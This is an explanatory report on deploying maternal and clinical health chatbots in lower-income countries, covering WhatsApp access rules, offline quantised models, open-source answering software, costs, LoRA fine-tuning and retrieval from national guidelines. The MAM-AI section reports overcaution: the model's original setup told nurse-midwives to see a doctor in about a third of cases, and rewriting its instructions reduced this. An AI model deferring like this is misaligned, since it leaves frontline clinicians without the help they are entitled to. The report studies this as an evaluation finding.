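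Competition authorities have forced Meta to retreat from the ban in some countries. Italy's authority opened an investigation in November 2025, the European Commission opened proceedings in December, and the Italian authority then made Meta suspend the ban in Italy. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed", according to Neowin. From 16 February 2026, it charged AI providers about $0.069 for each reply to an Italian user, as described in Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026). In Brazil, Meta lost in court and then had the ruling overturned, according to ContentGrip's *Meta starts charging for WhatsApp AI bots in Italy*.

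Meta nevertheless reopened WhatsApp to AI providers in 29 more European countries and in Brazil on 11 March 2026, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*. It dropped the charge in Europe from 13 May but kept it in Brazil. On 15 October it also let AI providers operate in Türkiye, free of charge. The ban remains in force everywhere else, including all of Africa and South and South-East Asia. If Meta decided that a ministry's chatbot in one of those regions was a general-purpose assistant, the ministry would have no local ruling to rely on, but it could still reach people through a text-message version if it had one.

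### Voice, and health workers as go-betweens

People who can't read need a spoken service, and recorded calls work on any phone. India's Kilkari, which had over 10 million subscribers in 2019, delivers a weekly recording from the 20th week of pregnancy until the child's first birthday. Ramesh and colleagues report that Kilkari seems to have improved some health behaviours. But it has trouble keeping subscribers, and it hasn't closed the gaps between richer and poorer women or between more and less educated women. Because Kilkari requires no reading, these remaining gaps suggest that literacy was only one of the obstacles. The calls are also one-way, so a worried mother can't ask questions.

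WhatsApp voice notes let people who can't read ask questions aloud. Software has to turn their speech into text before it can look for an answer, and any error at that step carries over into the reply. Approved answers work well as audio because a native speaker can record each one in advance. Text newly generated by a model needs a synthetic voice in the user's language, which may be poor or not exist. Voice notes also require a smartphone, which many people who can't read don't have.

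Reading a 450-character answer aloud takes about half a minute, and the listener can't skim ahead to the danger signs. A spoken answer should therefore start with any warning that the written version puts in its last line.

A community health worker can also ask the chatbot a question on someone's behalf. Ramesh and colleagues recommend a version of this for Assam, a state in north-eastern India, where a chatbot called askNivi sends pregnant women two or three messages a week and refers them to clinics. They want India's community health workers, known as ASHAs, to reinforce its advice, especially for women in remote areas or with less access to a phone. One author works for Nivi, the company behind the chatbot, and the article includes no test of the combination. But it makes sense at least for enrolment, because an ASHA can sign a woman up at home early in pregnancy, whereas women usually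 can't join MomConnect until their first clinic visit.

A go-between can ask follow-up questions and notice that a patient looks ill. But the patient has to wait for her to visit, and may not want to discuss contraception or a sexually transmitted infection with someone from the same village.

### Fitting a model onto a phone

A health worker without a reliable connection can still use a chatbot if the entire model runs on her phone. The main obstacle is memory. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 GB when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, which is more than most phones can spare. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The same model needs about 4 GB at 8 bits per parameter and about 2 GB at 4 bits.

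Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round. Suppose the parameters in one small group lie between −0.8 and 0.7. The software can cover that range with 16 values spaced 0.1 apart, and it stores 0.537 as 0.5. It also has to record the spacing for each group, which makes the real file slightly larger than 2 GB. Every parameter is a little off, but the errors go in both directions and largely cancel out when the model adds up thousands of terms.

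Running a model at 4 bits instead of 16 seems to reduce quality only slightly. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 E4B on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The model mentioned 32.8% of the key facts in expert answers at 4 bits and 32.0% at 16 bits. On HealthBench, a set of health questions graded against criteria written by doctors, it scored 0.054 at 4 bits and 0.071 at 16. The 4-bit score is about a quarter lower, but both scores are so close to zero that the difference doesn't mean much.

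Even at 4 bits, this model's file is 3.66 GB, probably because the "E" stands for "effective" and the figure of 4 billion leaves out some of its parameters.

### MAM-AI in Zanzibar

MAM-AI is an Android app that uses this model to answer clinical questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, a group of islands in Tanzania. Most women there give birth in government facilities, where the nurses often lack midwifery training to international standards. The guidelines that could help them are long, and looking things up online is slow and expensive. The app is a research prototype, and nurses have not yet used it in their work.

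The app runs entirely on the device and needs no connection once installed. It retrieves the three closest of 63,650 passages from 87 documents, and Gemma writes an answer with references to the source pages. Installing the app takes about 4.3 GB of storage, and a clinic can copy the files from a memory card if its connection is too slow to download them.

The documents come from WHO, Britain's NICE, Médecins Sans Frontières and professional colleges, among others. Zanzibar and Tanzania contributed mainly competency standards, service standards and training curricula. The clinical advice is therefore largely international and may not always suit a facility in Zanzibar. Ren found 16 conflicts among the documents, including one between two WHO documents on whether active labour starts when the cervix is 4 or 5 cm open.

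With its original instructions, the model told the nurse to see a doctor in about a third of the Kenyan cases, which is little help to someone who may be the most senior person on duty. Ren rewrote the instructions to say that the user is a clinician, that the answer should cover immediate treatment before referral, and that it may name standard drugs and doses. The table shows the effect, along with results for Gemma 3n (an earlier Google model of the same size) and Qwen3.5-397B (which is about a hundred times larger and runs only on servers).

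| Model and instructions | Key facts covered | "See a doctor" answers | Potentially harmful | Dangerous, out of 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 13.9% | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4, rewritten (MAM-AI) | 27.9% | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n, rewritten | 35.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, rewritten | 42.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0 |

Ren chose Gemma 4 over the more informative Gemma 3n because of the last two columns of the table. Gemma 3n suggested ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, which can cause brain damage, and about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Only one MAM-AI answer was flagged as dangerous. It gave advice on a choking child, and a second model rated it as correct first aid.

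The choice was right, but MAM-AI still leaves out most of what an expert would say, and nearly one answer in six could do some harm. Another language model produced these ratings, and no clinician has reviewed MAM-AI's answers. When Ren compared the rating model with doctors on HealthBench, its ratings matched theirs on 84% of the criteria the doctors considered met, but on only 68% of those they considered unmet.

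Searching the guidelines didn't improve the answers on average. Gemma 4 covered 32.8% of the key facts without retrieved passages and 27.9% with them. The search itself worked well, ranking third among seven systems, some of which run in the cloud, but the small model makes poor use of the passages. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When a question mentioned "severe nausea" in pregnancy, the app found a treatment section and named several drugs. When the same question used the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum, the app retrieved less useful passages, including a student exercise, and recommended only "an antiemetic". Ren kept the search because it lets a nurse check the source and can supply local details that the model lacks.

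The app took about 43 seconds per answer on the device's main processor, the default, and about 19 seconds on its graphics chip. Ren's target was under a minute. But these times come from a high-end tablet with 16 GB of memory, and from the original instructions, which produced shorter answers. Ren expects the cheaper devices common in the field to be about half as fast. The default would then take nearly a minute and a half, which is a long wait when a patient is bleeding. Battery drain and overheating during a full shift have not yet been measured.

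The app needs a phone with at least 6 GB of memory. A smaller version of Gemma 4 runs on 4 GB and answers in about half the time, but in a test without the guidelines, 26% of its answers were harmful to some degree, compared with 16% for the standard version. Clinics with the cheapest phones would therefore get the worst advice. Models of around 30 billion parameters, which need a server, lowered the rate to between 6% and 9%. A nurse with even an occasional connection would do better to use a server model whenever she can and keep the offline one as a fallback.

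MAM-AI also works only in English, although people in Zanzibar speak Swahili. Ren withdrew a bilingual version because nobody had tested its safety in Swahili. A planned field study with nurse-midwives did not take place because funding came late.

If a recommended dose changes, an offline app keeps the old one until someone installs the new documents on each phone. Ministry staff also can't see what nurses ask or which answers were wrong, and the app can't pass an urgent case to a helpdesk. A ministry that needs something offline now might do better with a fixed library of text and video. Ren cites one, the Safe Delivery App, which in a randomised trial in Ethiopia more than doubled birth attendants' skills in managing severe bleeding after birth.

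## Open-source software and open models

Ren could put Gemma 4 on a tablet for nurses in Zanzibar because Google lets anyone download the model's weights. But Google doesn't publish the text it trained the model on, so nobody outside the company can check what medical advice went into it. Many "open" health chatbots are also only partly open, so a ministry has to ask separately about the chatbot software, the model's weights, the training data and the health content.

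| If this part is open | The ministry can | It still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot software | Inspect and change the code, host it at home, hire a different contractor | A model, health content, and staff to run it |
| Model weights | Run and adapt the model on its own machines, and keep one version as long as it likes | Hardware, and tests of whether the answers are right |
| Training data | Look for outdated or foreign advice, and reuse the data for another model | Proof that the model's answers follow the data |
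| Health content | Translate and reuse answers that another country's health staff wrote | A review against its own national guidelines |

Open weights are easy to overrate. A ministry that downloads a model can test it as often as it likes, but its staff can't tell from the weights, which are billions of numbers, why the model recommended a particular drug. Some publishers also attach conditions to the use of their weights.

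Open health content gets much less attention, though it might save a ministry more work. Ravinutala explains that South Africa's health department and Reach Digital Health wrote MomConnect's cards for the most frequent questions, health professionals vetted them, and the government approved them. A ministry elsewhere could start from such cards, but it would have to check every one, and some would not suit its country, as Jacaranda found with Kenyan nutrition advice in Nigeria.

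### Ask-a-Question

Ask-a-Question (AAQ), IDinsight's open-source answering software, grew out of work on MomConnect's overloaded helpdesk. Verma and You (2024), in *Breaking language barriers with IDinsight’s generative AI tool*, report that the first version, from 2021–22, cut the helpdesk's workload by 60%. They hoped a better version could give 90% of people an instant answer. In September 2023, Google's philanthropic arm gave $1.1 million for an open-source successor (IDinsight, 2023). The first public version was released in February 2024.

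AAQ needs other software to receive WhatsApp messages and deliver its replies. Its answer service returns either the best-matching content cards or a model-written answer, depending on which of two addresses the chatbot's software calls. A separate urgency service labels messages as urgent or not. Staff write, edit and delete the cards in an admin app, where they can also change the urgency rules and test questions. According to IDinsight's *Question-Answering Service*, users can rate both the reply and the individual card. The two ratings help staff distinguish a bad search from a badly written card.

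The layer between AAQ and the models matters most for openness. AAQ's code specifies a task, such as "generate-response" or "translate", rather than a particular model, and a short settings file determines which model gets the request. The example file in IDinsight's *LLM Proxy Server* lists seven tasks: computing embeddings, detecting the language, translating, paraphrasing, checking that a message is safe to process, writing the answer, and checking that answer against the cards. An operator can change the supplier for any of these tasks by editing a line or two of the settings file.

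Editing the file is easy, but switching models can create more work. Different embedding models produce lists of numbers that aren't comparable, so a ministry that switches embedding models has to recompute the embeddings for all its cards. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. The ministry therefore has to repeat its tests after every switch, which will take much longer than editing the file.

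In the example file, all seven tasks go to OpenAI. According to IDinsight, an operator only has to supply an OpenAI key to set up a trial installation on a single computer.

IDinsight's *No more hallucinations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo did "remarkably well" on test data when used for the final check on a model-written answer, but that privacy rules or cost may rule out sending data to OpenAI. As alternatives, it offers another model run on the operator's own machines, or AlignScore, a small model built to check whether a text agrees with its source.

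### AAQ's current state

Much of AAQ's documentation is out of date. None of the OpenAI models in the example file is newer than January 2024. In February 2024, IDinsight (2024) announced that AAQ worked in English and Hindi, that other Asian and African languages would follow within six months, and that voice notes were planned for that year. But the documentation's home page still lists local languages and voice as "Coming Soon", and the introduction to the code lists Hindi as a future language, alongside Xhosa, Zulu and Igbo.

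Some of this is probably outdated documentation. For example, IDinsight's documentation lists chat as an upcoming feature, while Reach Digital Health says AAQ already holds short clarifying conversations with mothers. A ministry should still ask for a demonstration in its own language before relying on any documented feature.

MomConnect is the one well-documented user of the software. Reach Digital Health reports that it had received more than 880,000 questions by 2025, but *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026), an abstract from the same organisation, reports just over 600,000 by May 2025. The difference is about six months of use at the 45,000 messages a month that IDinsight reported in early 2024. The larger count may include questions to the older version. Either count is high enough to show that the software can handle a national service for mothers.

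IDinsight calls AAQ free and open-source but doesn't name a licence in its introduction to the code. A ministry's lawyers should find and read the licence before anyone builds on the software. Publishing code doesn't by itself give others the right to reuse it, and some licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes.

If IDinsight ran out of grant money, an open licence would also let the ministry keep using the code and pay someone else to maintain it, provided it could find someone willing. South Africa will soon depend on this kind of arrangement, because Reach is handing MomConnect's technology to the health department. ITU says MomConnect's open-source foundation lets partners adapt it without licensing barriers. Mozambique has already made its own version.

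### Paying per message or running a server

Verma and You write that with AAQ, "The only cost will be the infrastructure." They are right that there is no licence fee, but they leave out the cost of staff. AskGov's *AWS Deployment*, a guide to hosting the Singapore government's question-and-answer software on Amazon's cloud, allows four to six hours for installation by someone who already knows that cloud. After that, someone has to install security updates, test backups and respond when the service fails at night. IDinsight describes a similar Amazon setup for AAQ, with application servers, a database, a private network and a guarded entry point for developers.

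A ministry that uses a closed model doesn't have to provide the graphics processor that runs it, which is the hardest piece of hardware to provide. The supplier charges by use, so the ministry pays little on days when few people send messages. A ministry that runs its own open-weight model pays for the processor even when nobody is using the chatbot.

Take a service with 1,500 messages a day, roughly MomConnect's volume in early 2024, and another with 15,000, the current volume of PROMPTS. For closed models, Meta's current estimates are about 2 cents per message for a simpler model and 9 cents for a more complex one. For the open-weight model, suppose that:

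- a server with one graphics processor rents for $1.50 an hour, or $1,080 over a 30-day month
- the ministry rents a second as a spare, bringing the total to $2,160
- half of an engineer's time costs another $2,000 a month, on top of the staff that either option needs

The server and staff prices are round assumptions, and both vary a lot between countries. Together they come to $4,160 a month.

| Messages a day | Closed, simpler model | Closed, complex model | Own server, open-weight model |
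|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $900 | $4,050 | $4,160 |
| 7,000 | $4,200 | $18,900 | $4,160 |
| 15,000 | $9,000 | $40,500 | $4,160 |

A model that fits on one graphics processor competes mainly with the simpler closed model. On these numbers, the ministry's own server becomes cheaper at about 6,900 messages a day. Budgets that count only infrastructure leave out the engineer, which lowers that threshold to 3,600 and makes self-hosting look more attractive.

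Idle hardware accounts for most of the rest. If each answer takes five seconds of processor time, 1,500 answers a day take just over two hours, so the main server is idle for nearly 22 hours and the spare is idle all day. Answering 15,000 messages one at a time would keep the main server busy for almost 21 hours. Because most people write during the day, it would have to process several messages at once to keep up.

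The result depends heavily on the price per message, and Meta's estimates may be too high. If a closed model cost half a cent per message, the ministry would need almost 28,000 messages a day before its own server became cheaper. At 15,000 messages a day, PROMPTS would spend less with the closed model. The price per message could also be higher than it looks, because one question to AAQ can trigger several model requests.

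For comparison, ITU puts the cost of maintaining MomConnect at about $0.38 per user per year. Four model-written answers at 9 cents each would use up nearly all of that. Approved answers are much cheaper because the software needs a model only to find the right card, not to write a reply. A ministry worried about cost should probably consider approved answers before it considers buying servers.

Ministries can also rent an open-weight model from a cloud company and pay by use. They avoid paying for idle hardware and can run the same model with another provider if the price rises, but their users' messages still go to an outside company.

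### Fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation

Open weights let a ministry fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the answers it should give. Jacaranda did this to build UlizaLlama, its model for Swahili. Some suppliers of closed models also offer fine-tuning, but the customer can't download the fine-tuned model.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of expensive memory. Low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA, avoids most of that. The bulk of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix W converts a list of numbers x into a new list, Wx. LoRA leaves W exactly as it is and adds a correction from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

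output = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

Training changes only B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number r, called the rank, is small, and α is a fixed setting that controls the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the correction has no effect on the model when training begins.

LoRA greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. For example, one matrix W in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 parameters. With a rank of 16, B and A together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, one for every 128 in W. Across all the matrices that people usually adapt in this model, LoRA trains about 42 million parameters, half a percent of the total.

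This saving limits which matrices BA can be. If r is 1, B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), then the rows of BA are (3, 4) and (6, 8). Whatever numbers training puts into B and A, one row will always be a multiple of the other. With a rank of 16, every row is a mixture of the same 16 patterns, which are the rows of A. LoRA works when a limited number of patterns is enough to specialise the model, as it often is in practice.

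Zhao and Samey used LoRA with a rank of 64 to train their urgency model for MomConnect. Each training run took 36 to 48 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost less than $250 even at $5 an hour. They spent about $50 producing the training data and found that getting the data right was the difficult part.

### HelpMum's two models

A Nigerian study shows how much the training data matters. HelpMum runs two WhatsApp chatbots, MamaBot for maternal and child health and Vax-AI for vaccination. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately for each subject, using the same LoRA settings (rank 16), and compared both models with the original.

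The maternal model, MamaBot-Llama, was trained on more than 36,000 pairs of questions and answers. Some came from anonymised conversations with MamaBot. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated others, suited to Nigerian mothers, from web pages by WHO, UNICEF and African health organisations. About 32% of the data was clinician-curated and came from a Nigerian doctor's week-by-week pregnancy guides.

The vaccination model, Vax-Llama, was trained on just over 9,000 pairs. GPT-4o produced about 89% of them from web pages, and the rest came from conversations with Vax-AI. No clinician wrote or curated any of the pairs.

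GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 200 test questions, 100 on maternal health (including nutrition, complications and newborn care) and 100 on vaccination (including schedules, safety and special cases). Two Nigerian doctors rated every answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which model had produced it. They also flagged medical errors, safety concerns and advice that didn't fit the context.

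| | Maternal: original | Maternal: fine-tuned | Vaccination: original | Vaccination: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 4.17 | 4.38 | 4.57 | 4.34 |
| Safety | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.98 |
| Fit with African context | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Clarity | 4.04 | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Clinical trustworthiness | 4.09 | 4.38 | 4.28 | 4.07 |
| **Overall rating** | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
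| Medical errors flagged | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns flagged | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Poor fit with context flagged | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| **All flags** | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

Fine-tuning improved the maternal model, MamaBot-Llama, on every criterion but made the vaccination model, Vax-Llama, worse on all of them. The doctors preferred MamaBot-Llama's answer in 78% of cases. They had no clear preference between Vax-Llama and the original, even though Vax-Llama had nearly three times as many flags. Doctors comparing two answers may like a fluent one even if it contains a dangerous detail.

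The cold chain, the refrigeration that vaccines need from factory to clinic, accounted for 68% of Vax-Llama's safety problems. One doctor noted that the model underestimated how soon after mixing a vaccine must be used when the power is out. A mother is unlikely to ask about this, but a nurse might, and could then give children a vaccine that no longer works.

Ajibade and colleagues mainly blame the missing clinician content. They also suspect that training on text from another language model passed on that model's errors. Both explanations are plausible, but the two data sets also differed fourfold in size, and vaccination may be a harder subject. The original model also scored higher on vaccination, which left less room for improvement and more for decline. Training a third model on 9,000 maternal pairs, with the same share of clinician content, would help separate the effect of data set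 size from that of quality.

If the clinician content made up 32% of 36,000 pairs, it accounted for about 11,500 pairs, or nearly 290 for each of the 40 weeks of pregnancy. One doctor is unlikely to have written that many separately. Software may have split or reworded the guides, in which case the data was less varied than its size suggests.

The improvement is also less certain than the decline. If both models were equally prone to problems, a split at least as uneven as 14 flags to 7 would occur by chance almost one time in five, while one as uneven as 13 to 38 would occur less than one time in a thousand. Both odds understate the role of chance because they are calculated as if every flag were independent, although the two doctors rated the same answers and mostly agreed.

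Both doctors are co-authors and work for HelpMum, although Ajibade and colleagues call them independent. Hiding the models' names reduces the risk of bias, and the doctors did mark down one of their own organisation's models. The questions are a bigger weakness, because GPT-4o helped write them and had also written much of the training data. They may therefore resemble that data more than they resemble messages from Nigerian mothers, none of whom took part in the test.

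HelpMum describes both fine-tuned models as proprietary. The original weights are open, but that doesn't give Nigeria's health ministry, or any other, the right to reuse the models HelpMum built from them.

### Open-weight or closed

HelpMum's study doesn't compare its models with a closed one, but Zhao and Samey did compare theirs with closed models for sorting urgent messages. Their small Gemma 2 model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 3,000 test messages but did worse than GPT-4o and even GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version. All of these models are now out of date, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether open or closed models are better today.

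Size may matter more than openness. In Ren's tests, open-weight models with around 30 billion parameters gave harmful answers at most about half as often as the phone-sized Gemma 4. But larger models need more expensive servers, so a ministry with a small budget will often have to choose between hosting a small open-weight model and paying per message for a much larger closed one. For a chatbot that writes its own medical answers, the larger model is usually safer. If the chatbot only has to find the right approved answer, a small model may be good enough, because it can't change the wording.

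Privacy is the strongest argument for an open-weight model, because messages about HIV or a miscarriage can stay on machines that the ministry controls. But they stay there only if every task that handles them runs on those machines. A ministry could generate its answers with a local model and still send each question abroad to compute the embedding. Zhao and Samey wanted a local model partly for privacy, yet they apparently ran a sample of real MomConnect messages through Gemini, Google's closed model, to create their training data. A badly maintained local server can also leak messages.

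Open weights also protect a ministry from changes it didn't ask for. A supplier can withdraw a closed model or replace it with one that answers differently, and the ministry then has to test its service again on the supplier's schedule. If the ministry has downloaded the weights, it can keep using the tested version for as long as it wants. But someone has to replace the model to get improvements, and a ministry without engineers may still be running it years after much better ones have appeared.

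For a new service with a few hundred messages a day, it is probably better to start by renting, if national law allows it. The ministry should also build its own test set early, with several hundred real questions in the languages people use and the correct card for each. It can then compare a new model with the current one in an afternoon. Without one, it has no good way to tell whether switching would make the answers worse, so AAQ's easily edited settings file won't be much use.

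## Grounding answers in national guidelines and databases

Even an excellent model can give an answer that is right for another country. Suppose a mother writes, "My baby was born on 10 June 2026. When is the measles vaccine due?" Health Systems Trust, a South African non-profit, says that South Africa gives the first dose at six months, so the answer there is 10 December 2026. KEMRI-Wellcome (2026), a research programme in Kenya, says that Kenya gives it at nine months, so the answer there is 10 March 2027. WHO and UNICEF note that some countries wait until 12 months or later because of the local pattern of disease.

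A model that answers from memory could easily give nine months as the age for the first measles dose, because WHO recommends that age for countries where measles still spreads and infants run a high risk of dying from it. That is sound medical advice, but South Africa gives the first dose at six months, so following it would leave a baby there unprotected for three extra months. In Kenya, the model would be right about the first dose but could be wrong about the second. WHO recommends the second dose at 15 to 18 months, while Kenya schedules it at 18, so a mother who brought her child at 15 months would probably be told to come back later.

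Malaria drugs raise the same problem. WHO (2025) recommends six drug combinations for uncomplicated malaria caused by *P. falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite. A country usually chooses one or two as its first-line treatment and buys those. A chatbot that names one of the others is medically correct, but nearby clinics may not have the drug. The national choice can also change. Several countries plan to use more than one first-line treatment to slow drug resistance, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing* (2025).

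Models seem to lean towards American practice. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, wrote 731 pairs of cases about points on which the US and international editions of a clinical reference, BMJ Best Practice, disagree. Seven Gemini models, working without any reference text, scored 11.1 percentage points lower on the international cases. Some answers used British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, but still applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment, so an answer can sound local without following local practice. The international edition draws largely on American, British and European guidelines, so the gap could well be larger for Malawi or Timor-Leste. American practice is also changing, and WHO has asked Kenya not to follow recent shifts in US vaccine policy, according to The Standard's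 *As US shifts vaccine policy, WHO urges Kenya not to change course*.

The medical knowledge a model learns in training also goes out of date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, asked models 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. GPT-5, a model from 2025, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the old one 15% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop where a model's training data ended. New guidance probably appears in too few documents at first for a model to learn it well, so even a recently trained model can give outdated advice.

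### Kinds of national source

A "national medical database" can mean at least seven different things, and they need different software.

| Source | Typical question | How to find the answer | Needs the user's identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment guidelines | How do I treat malaria in pregnancy? | Text search | No |
| Vaccination schedule | When is the measles vaccine due? | Exact query by age; text search for explanations | No, only the child's age |
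| Essential medicines list | Should my clinic have this drug? | Exact query by generic name | No |
| Drug register | Is this brand licensed here? | Exact query by product name or number | No |
| Facility register | Which clinic near me delivers babies? | Exact query by place and service | No, only a location |
| Insurance records | Does my insurance cover this operation? | Exact query by member number | Yes |
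| Patient records | What was my last blood sugar result? | Exact query by patient number | Yes |

Text search suits guidelines because people describe the same problem in many different words. Registers are better searched with exact queries, because text search always returns the most similar entry, even when none matches. If a user asks about a counterfeit brand whose name differs by one letter from a licensed one, text search may return the licensed brand, while an exact query correctly returns nothing.

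The vaccination schedule works better as a small table than as a document. Someone enters each vaccine and the age it is due once, and ordinary software adds that age to the child's date of birth to calculate the due date. A language model may still help to extract the date of birth from the mother's message and phrase the reply, but it doesn't need to supply the schedule or do the arithmetic.

Individual patient records are much harder to connect to a chatbot than national guidelines. Singapore's CHAMP, a WhatsApp service for people with diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, draws on the public health system's patient records. When a patient has a blood sugar test at a public clinic, software recalculates a risk score from 27 variables and sends a message based on the result. According to GovInsider's *How Singapore's CHAMP chatbot became a scalable population health tool*,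 patients must register first and already have a record in the public system. A country whose clinics keep paper registers can't copy this, but it could put its guidelines and schedule into a chatbot now.

### From a PDF to a cited answer

Most guidelines reach the chatbot team as PDFs, so the first step in retrieval-augmented generation is cleaning them. Software extracts the text, and someone removes duplicates, page headers and pages with no medical content. For MAM-AI, the offline app for Zanzibar, Ren used a program that recognises page layout and recovers headings and tables.

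The next step is splitting the text into passages. Ren split it at headings instead of page breaks and began each passage with the headings it falls under. One passage lists when to "withhold or delay the drug", for instance when a woman takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute. Only the heading names the drug, magnesium sulphate, which nurses give to prevent fits. Without the heading, the passage would be useless or dangerous.

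The software then compares the question's embedding with each passage's, usually by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a question q and a passage p, each with n numbers:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (|q| · |p|)

Here |q| is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and |p| is the length of p. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers (MAM-AI's have 768), but this example uses three. If the question is (2, 1, 0) and a passage on measles vaccination is (4, 2, 1), the top of the fraction is 8 + 2 + 0 = 10, the lengths are 2.24 and 4.58, and the similarity is 0.98. A passage on family planning at (0, 1, 3) has a similarity of 0.14.

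Embeddings often miss small differences that matter. "Measles vaccine at six months" and "measles vaccine at nine months" have nearly the same embedding. Many systems therefore run a keyword search as well, usually with a formula called BM25. BM25 ranks a passage higher if the passage contains more of the question's words, gives rare words such as drug names more weight than common ones, and corrects for the passage's length.

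The software now has two rankings, but it can't simply add their scores, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1 and BM25 has no upper limit. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only positions instead. Each passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A passage that comes first by embedding but 12th by keyword gets 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303. One that comes third and second gets 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320, so it ranks higher. Adding 60 keeps the scores for top positions close together, so a passage that does well in both lists usually beats one that comes first in only one. Some systems then use a slower model that processes the question together with each leading passage to reorder them.

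The language model then writes the answer from the best few passages. Its instructions normally require it to indicate when the passages aren't enough. Ren stored the document's name, the page number and an identifier with every passage so that answers could cite their sources.

A person or program has to check that a cited page supports the claim. Ren tested this with one model that flagged suspicious answers and a second that sorted the flags. Even when given the correct passages, MAM-AI's model contradicted them or added unsupported claims in 3.3% of 2,989 answers. This kind of check compares answers only with the supplied passages, so it won't catch an answer that is wrong because it faithfully repeats and cites a superseded guideline.

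### How much grounding helps

In *An antibiotic chatbot*, Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues (2026) gave a small open-weight model the antibiotic guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals. It attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions and got 87% of those fully right. Without the guidelines, the same model got 11% right, and GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, got 46%. Another language model marked these answers. Infection specialists also reviewed answers to 57 human-written questions and found 81% fully correct.

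This seems to conflict with Ren's finding that retrieval didn't improve MAM-AI's answers on average, but the difference is probably mostly due to the questions. The best antibiotic depends on which drugs the local bacteria resist, so a model can't work out Oxford's choice from general medical knowledge. Ren's Kenyan cases mostly called for general knowledge that the model already had, and most of the clinical documents were international. Grounding should therefore help a ministry's chatbot most with questions where the country has made its own choice, such as schedules, first-line drugs and referral rules.

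The amount of reference text the model gets also matters. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that their best model followed US guidance in 83.1% of cases with no reference text and in 96.2% when given exactly the right section. Whole documents consistently worked less well than short sections because they also cover patients with other conditions or more severe disease. On the international cases, supplying the right edition raised scores by an average of 18.9 points, but only to 77.0%. The models missed many local details even when given the document.

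Finding the right document is easiest when the user names the disease. When Bergamaschi and colleagues had their best model choose up to five titles from a catalogue of 354, its choices included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of cases that gave symptoms without a diagnosis. Health workers can often name the disease in their questions, but mothers mostly describe symptoms.

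### Approved answers or new ones

| | Approved answer | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions that staff foresaw | Anything in the documents, including combinations of topics |
| Typical error | Correct text that answers a different question | Text that leaves out, distorts or adds to the source |
| Clarity | Staff can test the wording on users first, but it is the same for everyone | Fits the question, but nobody has read it before the user does |
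| Staff work | Writing, clearing and translating every answer, then revising it when guidelines change | Maintaining the documents, reviewing samples, and retesting after every change of model |

Teams that don't let a model write answers mainly fear that it will invent advice, as Ravinutala does for Ask-a-Question. CHAMP's team in Singapore likewise uses a model to interpret what its 28,000 patients write but sends them only fixed messages. Ngiam Kee Yuan, who heads the AI office at the health system that runs CHAMP, told GovInsider that this could change as models get more accurate.

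Generated answers are already much more accurate, but even a small error rate produces many errors in a large service. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' main test, between 0.18% and 0.87% of answers contained major errors, such as recommending a contraindicated drug or missing a sign of a life-threatening illness, depending on the model and setup. PROMPTS currently receives 15,000 questions a day, so even the lowest rate would mean 27 such answers daily. The test's clinical cases were harder than most mothers' questions, so the true number would probably be lower. Wrongly matched approved answers can also do harm, and nobody has published a comparable rate for them.

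The main argument for generating answers is coverage, since staff can't write an approved answer for every combination of symptom, week of pregnancy and medical history. *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype* describes how a team at The George Institute chose retrieval-augmented generation for India's community health workers because it wanted answers based only on Indian guidelines. To find out what the workers needed, the team printed 120 questions on cards and had them sort the cards by how often people asked each one. The workers also added questions, bringing the total to nearly 200. A ministry that prefers approved answers could use the same exercise to decide which ones to write first.

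*Clean & Clear* (2025) describes a system that seven doctors at a London hospital tried out. The model finds and extracts the relevant guideline text, with a reference, and doesn't interpret it. This leaves little room for the model to make things up, but the reader gets clinical language, which is harder for a mother to follow than for a doctor.

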